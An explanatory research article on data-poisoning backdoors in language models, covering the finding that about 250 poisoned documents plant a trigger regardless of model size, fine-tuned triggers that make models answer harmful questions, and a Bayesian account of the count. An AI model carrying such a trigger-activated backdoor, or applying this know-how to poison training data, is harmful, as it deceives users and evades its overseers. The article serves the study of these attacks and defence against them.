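# Backdoors learned from a few poisoned examples, and what they show about a network's prior

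## What are a backdoor and a low-prior behavior?

A backdoor in a neural network is a behavior that the network shows only when a particular feature appears in its input. Networks learn backdoors from their training data, usually because somebody has planted examples there to attack the finished system or to study such attacks. A language model with a backdoor might write ordinary prose until a certain rare phrase appears, and then write gibberish.

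In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained language models with this backdoor from scratch. The models had from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the numbers inside a network that training adjusts). The rare phrase is the trigger and the gibberish is the payload. The models learned to connect the two from poisoned examples, which are documents in which gibberish follows the trigger. At every model size, 250 poisoned examples were enough. The other training documents, called the clean data, do not contain the trigger and teach the model to write normally.

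Three percentages measure how well a model has learned such a backdoor. The attack success rate is the share of prompts with the trigger on which the model produces the payload. Clean accuracy is the share of prompts without the trigger on which the model writes normally. Near-trigger accuracy is the share of prompts with a similar-looking but different phrase on which the model writes normally. Souly and colleagues defined all three for a companion experiment, in which the trigger makes a model switch from English to German. Gibberish, unlike a switch of language, comes in degrees, so they measured it by perplexity, which is high when text is hard to predict from one word fragment to the next. They considered text visibly broken when perplexity rose by more than 50. Models trained with 250 or 500 poisoned documents ended with rises above 200.

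Near-trigger accuracy helps show whether a model has learned the narrow rule of responding only to the exact trigger. A model that learned to write gibberish after any odd-looking string would have a perfect attack success rate, and its clean accuracy could be close to perfect too, since ordinary prompts seldom contain odd-looking strings. Only its near-trigger accuracy would be low. In the German-switching experiments, near-trigger accuracy stayed high, so those models had learned something close to the narrow rule.

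### How much room a function takes up

Fix all the parameters of a network and it computes one function, a rule that assigns an output to every possible input. Many different parameter settings can compute the same function. So one can draw the parameters at random, from the distribution that engineers use to initialize a network before training, and ask how often the result computes a given function f. That probability is the prior volume of f, written P(f). In symbols,

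P(f) = ∫ 1[f_θ = f] p(θ) dθ,

where θ stands for the parameters, p(θ) for the distribution they come from, and the bracket equals 1 when the network with parameters θ computes f and 0 otherwise. A low-prior behavior is one that only functions of small prior volume show, small in comparison with functions that handle the clean data just as well without it.

Nobody can carry out this count for a large language model. Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep Learning Generalizes Because the Parameter-Function Map Is Biased Towards Simple Functions*, did it for a network with seven inputs, each 0 or 1, two hidden layers of 40 units and a single output of 0 or 1. This network has 128 possible input combinations, so a function is a list of 128 zeros and ones, and there are 2¹²⁸ (about 3.4 × 10³⁸) such lists. They drew up to ten billion parameter settings and counted how often each function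 came up.

If all functions had equal volume, ten billion draws would almost certainly not have produced the same one twice. In fact some functions came up again and again. The frequencies followed a Zipf curve, on which the r-th most common function has probability 1/(r × ln 2¹²⁸), so that the most common function alone accounts for about one draw in ninety. Extended over all the functions, the curve implies that prior volumes span some 39 orders of magnitude. (This is an extrapolation. Ten billion draws cannot show anything much rarer than one in ten billion.)

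The common functions were also simple. Valle Pérez and colleagues scored each one by its Lempel–Ziv complexity, which roughly counts the new patterns one meets in reading along the list of outputs, and every high-probability function scored low. The length of the shortest Boolean expression for a function gave a similar picture. They had expected this from a result in algorithmic information theory that caps the probability of an output under random sampling:

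P(f) ≤ 2^(−aK(f) + b).

Here K(f) approximates the length of the shortest description of f, and a and b are constants that depend on the network but not on f. Each extra unit of description length lowers the upper bound on f's probability by a constant factor. Functions whose probabilities are fairly close to this bound should account for most of the total probability.

A network's prior depends on how its parameters are drawn, because the draw affects the volumes. Modest changes to the draw made little difference in the 2018 experiments. But *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023), a follow-up on the same seven-input system, includes draws with much larger weights, which make the distribution depart from the Zipf curve. It still favors simple functions much more than a uniform draw does, but not enough for the trained network to generalize well when the target is simple.

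### What the training data add

Bayes' rule turns the prior into a posterior, the probability of each function once the training data S are in:

P(f | S) ∝ P(f) × P(S | f).

The likelihood P(S | f) is the probability that f assigns to the data S. For a classifier that must reproduce its training labels exactly, the likelihood is 1 if f gets every label right and 0 otherwise. The posterior is then the prior restricted to the functions that get every label right, rescaled to sum to one. A language model assigns a probability to each next word fragment, so the likelihood can fall between 0 and 1, and it is higher for functions that give the actual text more probability.

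Very small numbers are easier to handle as logarithms, which can be added instead of multiplied. A nat, the unit for natural logarithms, is a factor of e, about 2.72. A bit is a factor of 2, so a nat is about 1.44 bits. The 39 orders of magnitude in the Boolean experiment come to about 90 nats, or 130 bits. A backdoored function's prior penalty is the logarithm of the ratio of the clean function's prior volume to its own. Its likelihood gain is the number of nats by which it predicts a poisoned example better than the clean function does. Gains add up over the poisoned examples, which is why a count of examples can be evidence about a prior. The backdoored function becomes more probable than the clean one when the total gain exceeds the prior penalty. Clean data barely affect the comparison, because if both functions behave identically without the trigger, each clean document multiplies both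 likelihoods by the same amount.

The comparison has to be a ratio, because the absolute volumes are tiny for anything a trained network does. In *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, Scherlis and Belrose (2025) studied Pythia 31M, a language model with about 31 million parameters. They estimated that a random draw of parameters would have a one in 10 to the power of 360 million chance of landing in the region around the trained parameters where the network behaves almost identically. That is a negative log probability of more than 800 million nats. They are unsure how close the estimate is to the true value, but it illustrates that a small prior volume doesn't by itself prevent a network from learning a behavior, since the well-behaved model has a tiny prior volume too.

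### Does gradient descent respect these volumes?

This matters for real training only if training is sensitive to volume. Engineers train networks with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which starts from one random setting of the parameters and adjusts it batch by batch to reduce the error, rather than drawing random settings until one works. Valle Pérez and colleagues made an early check on their Boolean network by comparing how often training found each function with an estimate of that function's posterior probability. Plain SGD never reached zero error on the task, so they used two variants of it. For one target function, they found close agreement with some scatter, and they wrote that the question needed much more work.

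Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues did much of that work in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (2020). In their main experiment, they trained a network to tell odd digits from even ones in MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. The network was fully connected, with two hidden layers of 1,024 units. They trained it on 10,000 images, stopped as soon as it classified all of them correctly, and recorded its answers on 100 test images. They defined the network's function as those 100 answers, so there were 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, possible functions. They repeated the training a million times, each from a new random start.

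They drew the Bayesian sample from a Gaussian process, because guessing parameters until 10,000 labels came out right was impractical. A Gaussian process is a distribution over functions in which the outputs on any finite set of inputs are jointly normal, and a randomly drawn network of infinite width behaves as one. They conditioned the process on the training data by calculation and drew a million functions from the result. The two samples shared 913 functions, which made up 97.70 percent of the SGD sample and 99.96 percent of the Gaussian-process sample. Under either method, a few tens of the 10³⁰ possible functions accounted for 90 percent of the probability, and the two estimates for the most probable functions typically agreed to within a factor of ten. The researchers found broadly similar correlations with other optimizers, with convolutional networks on pictures of clothing, and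 with a recurrent network on film reviews.

Their heuristic explanation is that if one function's volume is many orders of magnitude larger than another's, SGD probably also reaches it from a larger set of starting points, whatever the details of the path. This should hold only where the differences in volume are large enough to outweigh everything else, and the agreement between the optimizer and Bayesian sampling did weaken where the differences were smaller. When Mingard and colleagues replaced 20 percent of the training labels with random ones, the functions found by both methods still made up 99.3 percent of the posterior but only 24.3 percent of what the optimizer found. The optimizer reached many functions that Bayesian sampling would almost never produce, and it misclassified 13.4 percent of the test images, compared with 5.8 percent for the Gaussian process.

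That result is some evidence about backdoors, though it didn't test them. Poisoned examples are much rarer than one in five, and they follow a consistent rule, unlike random labels. But both kinds of data pull a network away from the simplest function that would fit the rest of the data. The main experiment also identified a function only by its answers on 100 ordinary digits, so it would have counted networks with and without a backdoor as the same function unless a triggered image happened to be among the 100. The close agreement is therefore about ordinary behavior, and doesn't show that the same holds for hidden exceptions.

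On the Bayesian sampling view, gradient descent finds a given function about as often as one would get it by sampling parameters at random and keeping only the samples that fit the data. Researchers have since tested this directly only in small networks and simplified models, with mixed results.

*Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko, 2026) studied networks whose weights can only be +1 or −1, which made it possible to estimate how many weight settings fit the training data at each level of test accuracy. With 30 training images, gradient training beat random sampling by about 17 to 30 percentage points of test accuracy. With 600, the lead was between 5 and 14 points. This suggests that volume matters more as data accumulate, which gives some support for applying the view to language models, although a lead of several points is still significant. *Do Neural Networks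 Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues, 2025) proved results for matrix factorization, a simplified model of a neural network. Widening the network makes random sampling generalize worse, until it does no better than ignoring the training data, while deepening it makes random sampling generalize better. *Almost Bayesian* (2025) compared SGD's solutions on small fully connected networks with an approximate posterior and found that they matched almost entirely, but only after a mathematical adjustment that flattens or sharpens the distribution. Scherlis and Belrose think the strict version of the view is probably false for real networks. They defend a looser version, in which volume determines which of several separate low-error regions training reaches, but not the exact point within that region. The looser version is enough for the argument about backdoors,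 because that argument concerns large differences in volume.

### The puzzle

The function "write normally, except after this phrase" takes longer to describe than "write normally", because the description must also specify the phrase and what to do after it. If functions with longer descriptions have smaller volumes, the backdoored function should have the smaller volume.

Counting also suggests that any particular backdoor has a low prior. A model cannot have two different phrases as its only trigger, so the functions with exactly one exception, one for each possible phrase, are mutually exclusive and must divide the family's total volume. With a million candidate phrases, the average share is a millionth, which puts a typical member about 14 nats below the family as a whole. There are far more than a million possible phrases, so the average share is even smaller. Yet networks of very different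 sizes learn the particular exception that the poisoned examples specify from a few hundred documents, in training sets of billions of words.

One interpretation is that the prior does little to prevent behaviors that training rewards. The prior penalizes a particular exception, perhaps heavily, but learning the exception raises the log-likelihood of each poisoned example by many nats, and the total gain soon exceeds the penalty. If that is right, a network could learn any narrow behavior, planted or not, that raises the likelihood of the training data or earns reward in later training. A modest number of examples or rewarded attempts could be enough, even if random parameters would almost never produce the behavior.

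Alternatively, backdoors may never have been very improbable. The counting argument compares one exception with the family of all exceptions, but the penalty depends on how probable that exception is relative to the clean function. The count doesn't establish how large the family is relative to the clean function. A function that is normal on every possible string may itself be rare. If most of the volume near normal behavior belongs to functions with some oddity, a given oddity could be only slightly less probable than the clean function. It also seems plausible that a language model already has many conditional behaviors, such as changing language or register on a cue, so adding another carries only a small penalty. In that case, the ease of planting a backdoor shows that triggered behaviors have a small penalty, but it is much weaker evidence about behaviors that really are improbable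 under the prior.

The two accounts make different predictions about more complicated behaviors. If backdoors are easy to learn only because they have short descriptions, then triggers and payloads with longer descriptions should take noticeably more examples to learn, whereas if the prior is weak in general, the number of examples needed should hardly change.

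## How many poisoned examples does it take?

Researchers long measured poison as a share of the training data. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) built a street-sign classifier that mistook stop signs for speed limit signs when they had a particular sticker on them. Their attacker controlled the whole training process and could use any amount of poison, but they noted that earlier work usually gave the attacker a fixed proportion of the data. They cite one example in which an attacker who poisoned 10 percent of the data could make a system misclassify a chosen class 99 percent of the time. In *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning*, Wan, Wallace and colleagues (2023) found that as few as 100 poisoned examples made their language models rate negative texts as positive whenever a chosen name appeared, though 100 was still about 2 percent of their roughly 5,000 training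 examples. *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) still uses percentages, giving 5 percent or lower as the usual range in earlier research.

How much poison a large model should be expected to need depends heavily on whether the requirement is a percentage of the training data or a fixed number of examples. Souly and colleagues cite 2024 experiments by Zhang and others that poisoned 0.1 percent of the pretraining data. Pretraining is the first and longest stage of a language model's training, on a huge collection of text. At that rate, a model trained on 260 billion tokens (words or fragments of words) would need 260 million tokens of poison. Zhang's group trained models of every size on the same amount of text, so their results couldn't show whether a bigger training set needs more poison.

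The Bayesian comparison suggests that adding clean documents should leave the required number of poisoned examples about the same, because clean documents barely affect the comparison. If an attacker needed to poison a fixed percentage of the training data, something would be wrong with this Bayesian view of training.

### Pretraining from scratch

Souly and colleagues trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. Each model trained on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a common rule for using a computing budget well, so the smallest saw about 12 billion tokens and the largest 260 billion. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into these training sets.

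In this design, larger models also get larger training sets. Larger models might need fewer poisoned examples while the extra clean data dilutes the poison, and the two effects might cancel. This is plausible because Wan and colleagues had found larger models easier to poison. With 100 poisoned examples, their 3-billion-parameter model made the planted error more than twice as often as their 770-million-parameter one. So Souly and colleagues also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on double the usual amount of text, which gave 24 combinations of model size, training set and poison count. They trained each combination three times from different random starts, for 72 models in all, and tested the models on 300 text excerpts with and without the trigger.

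At every model size tested, 250 poisoned documents planted a reliable backdoor, but 100 did not. For the 13-billion-parameter model, 250 documents were about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016 percent of the training data. This is about 600 times less than an attacker would need if the rule were to poison 0.1 percent of the data.

The trigger's effect varied between models, according to charts published by the AI company Anthropic, which ran the study with the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. With 250 poisoned documents, the trigger raised perplexity at the end of training by about 240 in the smallest model and by roughly 400 to 520 in the other three. With 500 documents, the increase was between about 355 and 460 in all four models. All of these increases are far above the 50 that the researchers counted as visible damage.

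The timing within each run is probably better evidence than the final scores. In the runs with 500 poisoned documents, perplexity after the trigger began to climb about a quarter of the way through training. With 250, it began to climb about halfway through in most models. Both points come after roughly 125 poisoned documents. In models with 7 and 13 billion parameters, the climb started after about 100 to 125 documents, and in those with 600 million, after about 150 to 250. This also explains why the runs with 100 documents failed, since they ended about where the climb would have started.

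The timing matters because trying only 100, 250 and 500 poisoned documents could easily miss a dependence on model size of less than a factor of two. The finer-grained curves show no sign that larger models need more poisoned documents. If anything, larger models needed slightly fewer. Halving or doubling the training set also made little difference. Within each of the two model sizes, the climb came at about the same number of poisoned documents, although the amount of clean text varied fourfold.

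This doesn't entirely rule out a cancellation. Souly and colleagues write that if clean data dilute the poison even slightly, the larger models must be making up for it by being easier to poison. But any dilution would have to be small to stay hidden over a fourfold range.

### A second behavior

Gibberish is an unusually crude payload, since the model only has to stop producing sensible text. Souly and colleagues therefore repeated the test with a backdoor that switches the model's output from English to German. The model then has to write fluent text, and success is still easy to measure.

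The researchers took copies of Pythia 6.9B, an openly available language model, saved at three points in its original training: after 35,000, 71,000 and 142,000 of its 143,000 batches. A batch is the group of examples used to compute one adjustment of the parameters, and each of Pythia's batches holds 1,024 passages. They continued training each copy on batches of only poisoned passages, using the same learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment, for all three. After four such batches, every copy had a high attack success rate, although the latest had already trained on about four times as much clean text as the earliest. With Pythia's original learning rates, which were higher early in training, the number of batches needed was about the same, but the results from the earliest copy were noisier.

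So a model trained on four times as much ordinary English is no harder to poison into switching to German. This agrees with the Bayesian comparison, but the test differs somewhat from the runs with gibberish because all the clean text came before the poison instead of being mixed with it.

### Fine-tuning and the fitted formula

Fine-tuning, which trains a finished model further on a much smaller dataset, takes so little compute that researchers can repeat it on the same model with very different amounts of clean data. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, and GPT-3.5-turbo, which OpenAI let customers fine-tune through its service. In the main task, they trained each model to refuse harmful questions normally but answer them when the trigger was present. The datasets had from 1,000 to 100,000 examples in total.

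Again, the number of poisoned examples mattered more than their share of the dataset. On the German task, attack success on GPT-3.5-turbo passed 80 percent at between 50 and 90 poisoned examples, whether the dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. Ninety examples are 9 percent of the smallest dataset and 0.09 percent of the largest. Most of these data points come from only two or three runs, and many of those with 100,000 examples come from only one.

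For Llama, the researchers summarized the results in a formula:

ASR = 0.86 · n^(−0.86^β)

Here ASR is the attack success rate, n is the total number of fine-tuning examples and β is the number of poisoned ones. The term 0.86^β equals 1 when there is no poison, and it shrinks by 14 percent with each poisoned example. At the start, then, the attack success rate is 0.86/n, which is practically zero. As β grows, the exponent approaches zero, n to that power approaches 1, and the attack success rate approaches a ceiling of 86 percent. Putting numbers into the formula gives:

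| Poisoned examples | Attack success, 1,000 examples in total | Attack success, 100,000 examples in total |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 19% | 7% |
| 20 | 61% | 49% |
| 30 | 80% | 76% |
| 40 | 85% | 84% |

One can also solve for the price of extra clean data. Two datasets of sizes n₁ and n₂ give equal success when

0.86^β₁ · ln n₁ = 0.86^β₂ · ln n₂,

and therefore

β₂ − β₁ = ln(ln n₂ / ln n₁) / ln(1/0.86).

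Going from 1,000 to 100,000 examples raises the logarithm of n by a factor of 5/3. The natural logarithm of 5/3 is about 0.51, and dividing by 0.15 gives 3.4, so a dataset a hundred times larger requires between three and four more poisoned examples. Reaching 50 percent success would take about 17 poisoned examples in the small dataset and about 20 in the large one. If success depended on the percentage of examples that were poisoned, the large dataset would need about 1,700.

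In general, the number of poisoned examples needed grows with the logarithm of the logarithm of n, the size of the dataset. Squaring n, say from a thousand to a million, would add fewer than five to that number.

The formula is much less reliable than the measurements behind it. Souly and colleagues found it by symbolic regression, in which a program searches for a simple equation that fits the data. They warn that many different functions behave alike over the range they tested, and that small changes in the data, or in the mathematical operations the program can use, can produce a different equation. They say they picked the simplest accurate equation that contained the success rate, the dataset size and the poison count, so the presence of n in the Llama formula is not itself evidence that dataset size matters.

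The formula also fails in places. Its average error is below one percentage point, but it can't go above 86 percent, and one closely examined Llama model, with 100 poisoned examples out of 1,000, complied with 96 percent of the harmful questions that contained the trigger.

For GPT-3.5-turbo on the German task, the fitted equation is ASR = (2/n)^(0.9^β). As printed, it predicts 80 percent success at about 32 poisoned examples for the smallest dataset and 37 for the largest, well short of the 50 to 90 that the researchers report. Rounding could explain the gap, since a base of 0.94, which also rounds to 0.9, would give about 54 and 63. For this model, a hundredfold increase in data could therefore require five more poisoned examples or nine, either of which is far less than a hundredfold increase in poison. The printed equation is too imprecise to show which figure is right.

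The Pythia fit has no n in it at all:

ASR = (4.7 × 10⁻³)^(0.37^β).

In this case β evidently counts fully poisoned batches, since a value of 4 gives 90 percent success.

*SilentCall* (2026) also provides evidence that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their percentage. It covers 161 fine-tuning runs on a 4-billion-parameter model with a more demanding payload. None of the runs with fewer than 750 poisoned examples reached 90 percent attack success, even when poison made up almost half of the data, which shows that a high percentage can't make up for a low count. Success became common from about 1,000 poisoned examples. The amount of clean data varied only fourfold, so this is a weaker test of dilution than the Llama runs.

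The "near-constant" in the title of Souly and colleagues' paper applies within one setup, where the number of poisoned examples needed barely changes as clean data are added. Between setups, the number ranges from about 20 to the roughly 4,000 in the four Pythia batches.

### When the percentage does matter

Poison can do harm without a trigger, and then its share of the data matters. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, mixed corrupted text into the training data of small language models and measured how much worse the models became at predicting ordinary text. The relative rise in perplexity, Δ, followed a power law in the poison rate ε:

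Δ ≈ C · ε^a.

The exponent a varied with model size and length of training. In the simplest case that Halder and colleagues analyze, training minimizes a weighted average of the error on clean data and the error on poison. A small amount of poison then shifts the parameters in proportion to ε, and because the clean error is flat around its minimum, the damage grows as ε². Unlike in this simple case, the exponents for their trained models were not whole numbers, and they spend most of the paper looking for a reason.

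The Bayesian comparison predicts this contrast with backdoors. Clean documents drop out of the comparison only if the two functions behave identically on clean text. When the poison has no trigger, a network can't fit it without changing what it does on ordinary inputs, so the clean data count as evidence against fitting it, and the outcome depends on the proportion of poisoned to clean data. A trigger marks off a set of inputs about which the clean data provide little evidence. The near-constant count therefore applies to behaviors that a network can keep separate from everything else it does.

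### What changes the number

The learning rate has a much larger effect than the amount of clean data. OpenAI's fine-tuning service lets customers scale the learning rate by a multiplier, which Souly and colleagues varied on the German task, with 1,000 examples in total. About 20 poisoned examples were enough for 80 percent success at a multiplier of 16, compared with about 90 at a multiplier of 1. Llama also needed more poisoned examples at lower learning rates.

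The number of poisoned examples needed depends on the learning rate, which makes it harder to infer a prior from these counts. A posterior distribution has no learning rate, so a training process that sampled from it exactly would need the same number of examples at any setting. The measured count must therefore partly reflect how far each update moves the parameters. Two laboratories could train the same network on the same data at different learning rates and get counts that differ several-fold, even with the same prior and likelihood.

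In further runs on Pythia, Souly and colleagues separately varied the number of poisoned passages in each poisoned batch and how often such batches came. Putting more poisoned passages in each batch increased the total number needed, but changing the frequency of poisoned batches made no difference to the total.

They propose that success depends mainly on the number of poisoned examples, but also on how many training adjustments include them. Training makes one adjustment per batch, averaged over the batch's examples, so a thousand poisoned passages in a single batch would move the network toward the backdoor once, while the same passages spread over a thousand batches would move it a thousand times, by a smaller amount each time.

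This probably helps explain an apparent mismatch in the pretraining results. Four full batches of Pythia's are about 4,100 poisoned passages, some sixteen times more than the 250 documents that sufficed for gibberish. A few hundred documents scattered through billions of tokens would mostly land in different batches, where each can contribute its own push. (The payloads and the learning rates differed as well, so the comparison is a loose one.)

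The effect of order is less clear. In the Llama experiments, the researchers either spread the harmful questions, both poisoned and clean, evenly through fine-tuning, put them all before the harmless examples, or put them all after. They did this for datasets of 1,000 and 10,000 examples, with five runs for each point.

Their descriptions agree that 100 or more poisoned examples at the end of training worked well with a constant learning rate, and about 20 did not. They also agree that late poison was much less effective when the learning rate declined over the run, because the adjustments to the network had become very small by then.

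Souly and colleagues give conflicting accounts of how well poison works at the beginning of fine-tuning. In the text, they write that 20 poisoned examples are enough at the beginning but not at the end. They infer that fine-tuning on harmless data makes a backdoor harder to learn afterwards but does not completely remove one already learned. In the chart captions, they describe poison at the beginning as mostly ineffective and spreading it evenly as the best arrangement. In a related experiment, a long stretch of clean fine-tuning after the poison reduced attack success to nearly zero, regardless of the number of poisoned examples.

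Both descriptions could be right if 20 early examples leave a weak backdoor that partly survives. It would be more effective than a backdoor from 20 late examples but much less effective than one from 20 examples spread evenly. The wording of the descriptions is consistent with this explanation but doesn't establish it. Until someone repeats the experiment, the result for late poison is the one to rely on.

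When the poisoned examples came at the end of fine-tuning, fewer were needed in a 1,000-example run than in a 10,000-example one, so in this setting earlier clean data made the backdoor harder to learn. On Pythia, four times as much clean pretraining had made no difference. Souly and colleagues say they have no good explanation for the fine-tuning result and call it path dependence, meaning that the outcome depends on the route training takes. Bayes' rule gives the same posterior whatever order the data arrive in, so this is a second way, besides the learning rate, that the number of poisoned examples needed depends on the optimizer.

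Which examples are poisoned can matter more than any of this. In *Pick Your Poison*, Muhamed, Diab and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on three different backdoors. They held the clean data, the trigger, the payload and the number of poisoned examples fixed, and changed only which examples carried the poison. Attack success ranged from 3 to 80 percent. Most published counts come from examples picked more or less at random, so they show how many typical examples an attack needs. The minimum is probably lower than these counts, and some sets of the same size would fail.

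### Larger models and harder behaviors

Souly and colleagues tested a narrow range of backdoors and leave open whether more complex ones take more examples. Anthropic notes that earlier researchers had found it harder to plant backdoors that produce vulnerable code or bypass safety training than ones that produce gibberish. Souly and colleagues also did not put their models through all the training that turns a pretrained model into a product, and the shorter versions of that training they tried weakened the backdoors considerably.

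One later result suggests that these reservations matter. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tried to teach a 4-billion-parameter model a harder behavior for use as a software agent. They put 2,500 poisoned documents into its pretraining data, ten times the 250 that had been enough for gibberish. After further training on clean data, the model showed the behavior on only 1.4 percent of triggered prompts, even with 32 attempts at each. The exact figure means little, because it comes from a single run and another run with twenty times more poison did slightly worse, but 250 documents are clearly not enough to teach every behavior.

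Model size is the other open question. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) points out that 13 billion parameters is far below the size of the leading models. The trend from 600 million to 13 billion doesn't suggest that larger models would need more poison, and the slightly earlier climb in the bigger models suggests they would need less. But nobody appears to have published a comparable test of different poison counts on models with more than 13 billion parameters.

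The closest case is *Gaperon* (2025), a family of English-French language models whose developers planted harmless language-switching backdoors during pretraining so that others could study them. The largest model, with 24 billion parameters, switched language on more than 98 percent of triggered inputs. But the developers used 25,600 poisoned examples for each trigger, about a hundred times the number that Souly and colleagues needed for gibberish, and did not look for the minimum. A model of that size can learn a backdoor, but it is unknown whether 250 examples would have been enough.

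## How large a prior disadvantage can those examples outweigh?

If training worked like Bayesian updating, the number of poisoned examples that a network needs would measure how improbable the backdoor was beforehand. Nobody appears to have published this short calculation to explain why that number is nearly constant, though *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning* (Manoj and Blum, 2021) reached a similar conclusion about clean data by a different method.

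### The odds

Call the clean function C, and call the backdoored function, which differs from it only after the trigger, B. Before training, B is less probable than C by the prior penalty K:

P(B) / P(C) = e^(−K).

Clean documents leave these odds unchanged, and each poisoned example multiplies them by e^G, where G is its likelihood gain. After m poisoned examples and any number of clean documents,

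P(B | data) / P(C | data) = exp(mG − K).

B becomes the more probable function once m exceeds K/G. If the gains differ between examples, their sum replaces mG. These differences may partly explain why Muhamed and colleagues saw attack success range from 3 to 80 percent with a fixed number of poisoned examples.

The formula also implies that the probability of B rises abruptly. If G is 20, each poisoned example multiplies the odds of B by about 485 million, so one or two examples should take B from very unlikely to nearly certain.

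### What one poisoned example is worth

At first sight, a document full of gibberish should greatly favor a model that predicts gibberish. In the pretraining runs of Souly and colleagues, each poisoned document contained 400 to 900 tokens drawn at random from the whole vocabulary. A model that predicts ordinary prose might do 5 nats worse on each of these tokens than a model that predicts random tokens. Over 650 tokens the difference is 3,250 nats, so 250 such documents would outweigh a prior penalty of more than 800,000 nats.

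But C wouldn't keep expecting prose. Language models adjust their predictions to the text so far, and after a few random tokens even a model without the rule expects more gibberish. Most of its loss comes at the point where the gibberish begins. Suppose C allows a small chance s, at each token, that the text will break into gibberish, and that after the break it predicts as well as B does. Then C gives the whole stretch about s times the probability that B gives it, whether the stretch is 400 tokens long or 900, and so

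G ≈ ln(1/s).

A gain of 20 nats corresponds to a break about once in 485 million tokens. An estimate from the poisoned data is similar. If the poisoned documents were the only source of such gibberish, 250 of them in 260 billion tokens would produce about one break per billion tokens. The best function that ignores the trigger would set s to that rate, which makes G about 21. For the smallest model, trained on 12 billion tokens, G would be about 18. Garbled text on ordinary web pages would raise s and lower the gain. But a real network may need many tokens to adjust after a break, especially early in training, and each token before it adjusts adds to the gain. So 20 nats is a reasonable figure for illustration, but nobody has measured the actual gain.

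A similar limit applies to other payloads. Any competent model predicts more German after the first three words of a German sentence, and a model that has begun to answer a harmful question will usually continue. In both cases the trigger helps predict when the output changes, but it helps little with predicting the text that follows.

### Working the numbers

With G at 20 nats per document, 250 documents outweigh a prior penalty of 5,000 nats, or about 7,200 bits. At eight bits per character, that is enough for a 900-character paragraph, which could describe a far more complicated rule than "write gibberish after this phrase".

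Four poisoned documents should be enough to outweigh a prior disadvantage of 100 bits. For the gibberish backdoor, 100 bits may be a reasonable guess. Specifying three particular tokens from a vocabulary of about 200,000 takes 53 bits, which leaves 47 for the instruction to write random tokens after them.

The measured number of poisoned documents is far above four. On this account, the failure at 100 documents means that K is more than 2,000 nats. The models began to write gibberish after roughly 125 poisoned documents, which would put K near 2,500 nats, or 3,600 bits. So either the rule's disadvantage under the network's prior is about 36 times the length of a sensible description of the rule, or most of those 125 documents are needed for something other than overcoming the prior.

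### What more clean data would add

The comparison so far assumes that B never misfires. In practice, a network has to learn to detect the trigger, and a crude detector would sometimes respond to clean text too.

Suppose the detector responds to a share q of clean documents, and each mistake costs L nats. Over N clean documents, the expected cost is NqL. A more selective detector avoids this cost, but it is also less probable under the prior. If one divides all documents into 1/q equally likely groups, and the detector responds to just one group, then singling out the right group costs ln(1/q) nats. The best compromise minimizes

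ln(1/q) + NqL.

Setting the derivative to zero gives q = 1/(NL), and the minimum is ln N + ln L + 1. The prior penalty therefore grows with the natural logarithm of the number of clean documents. The training sets of Souly and colleagues ran from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens, a factor of about 43, which adds ln 43, or about 3.8 nats, to the penalty. With G at 20, about a fifth of one poisoned document offsets that increase. The penalty stops growing once the detector picks out the trigger exactly, because it then makes no mistakes on clean text, however much there is.

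A second effect works in the opposite direction. If the poison is the main source of gibberish, more clean text makes a break into gibberish rarer, so C assigns it a lower probability and G rises. With K at 2,500 nats, the threshold would fall from about 140 documents for the smallest model to about 120 for the largest. The larger models started to write gibberish slightly sooner, but they may learn more from each example, so this is at best weak evidence for the effect.

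In fine-tuning, the refinement predicts too little growth in the number of poisoned examples needed. A hundredfold increase in clean data should add ln(100), or 4.6 nats, which about a quarter of an example would outweigh at G = 20. The formula that Souly and colleagues fitted to their Llama runs implies between three and four more examples. G would have to be about 1.4 nats to match that, which seems too low for an answer that the model would otherwise refuse to give. The mismatch may not matter much, since the formula is loosely determined and the two predictions differ by about three examples.

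Clean data also affect a third function, one that shows the payload on every input. This function fits the poisoned examples too and may be simpler than B, but the clean documents make it improbable. *SilentCall* reports that clean examples kept its backdoor conditional on the trigger, and that the backdoor stopped being hidden when poisoned examples outnumbered clean ones. A network therefore needs some clean data to learn a backdoor rather than a general change in behavior, but adding more beyond that point should make little difference.

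### Other explanations of the count

Manoj and Blum studied classifiers that learn by picking a function with the fewest errors on the training data. In their basic case, clean inputs vary only in some of the features that the classifier can use, and the trigger changes a feature that clean inputs leave at zero. They proved that a backdoor attack then succeeds if the number of poisoned examples is at least of the order of

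(VC + ln(1/δ)) / r.

Here r is the error rate on triggered inputs that the attacker will tolerate, and δ is the chance that the attack fails. VC is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, the largest number of inputs that the available functions can label in every possible way. The number of clean examples must exceed a similar minimum but has no maximum. Manoj and Blum point out that the poisoned share can therefore be vanishingly small, as long as there are enough poisoned examples. Their paper came four years before Souly and colleagues measured the effect in language models.

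In that theorem, VC has the same role as K, but it measures everything the classifier could learn instead of the prior penalty on one function relative to another. For neural networks, VC grows at least in proportion to the number of parameters. The guarantee would therefore require billions of poisoned examples for a model with 13 billion parameters, and more for larger models. So the theorem explains why clean data don't matter at a given model size, but not why 250 documents are enough at every size. A prior penalty can stay small in a huge network because most of the functions the network could compute are extremely improbable and hardly affect the comparison.

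Both accounts require that the network can add the exception without changing its ordinary behavior. Manoj and Blum formalize this as memorization capacity, the number of separate sets of irrelevant inputs that a classifier could label arbitrarily while still labeling ordinary inputs correctly. They also describe a case where an attack must fail. If the learner may use only functions that separate the two classes by a wide margin with weights of limited size, and the trigger changes the input by less than that margin, then no permitted function fits a training set with enough poison. In Bayesian terms, the prior probability of B is zero, so K is infinite and no number of examples can outweigh it.

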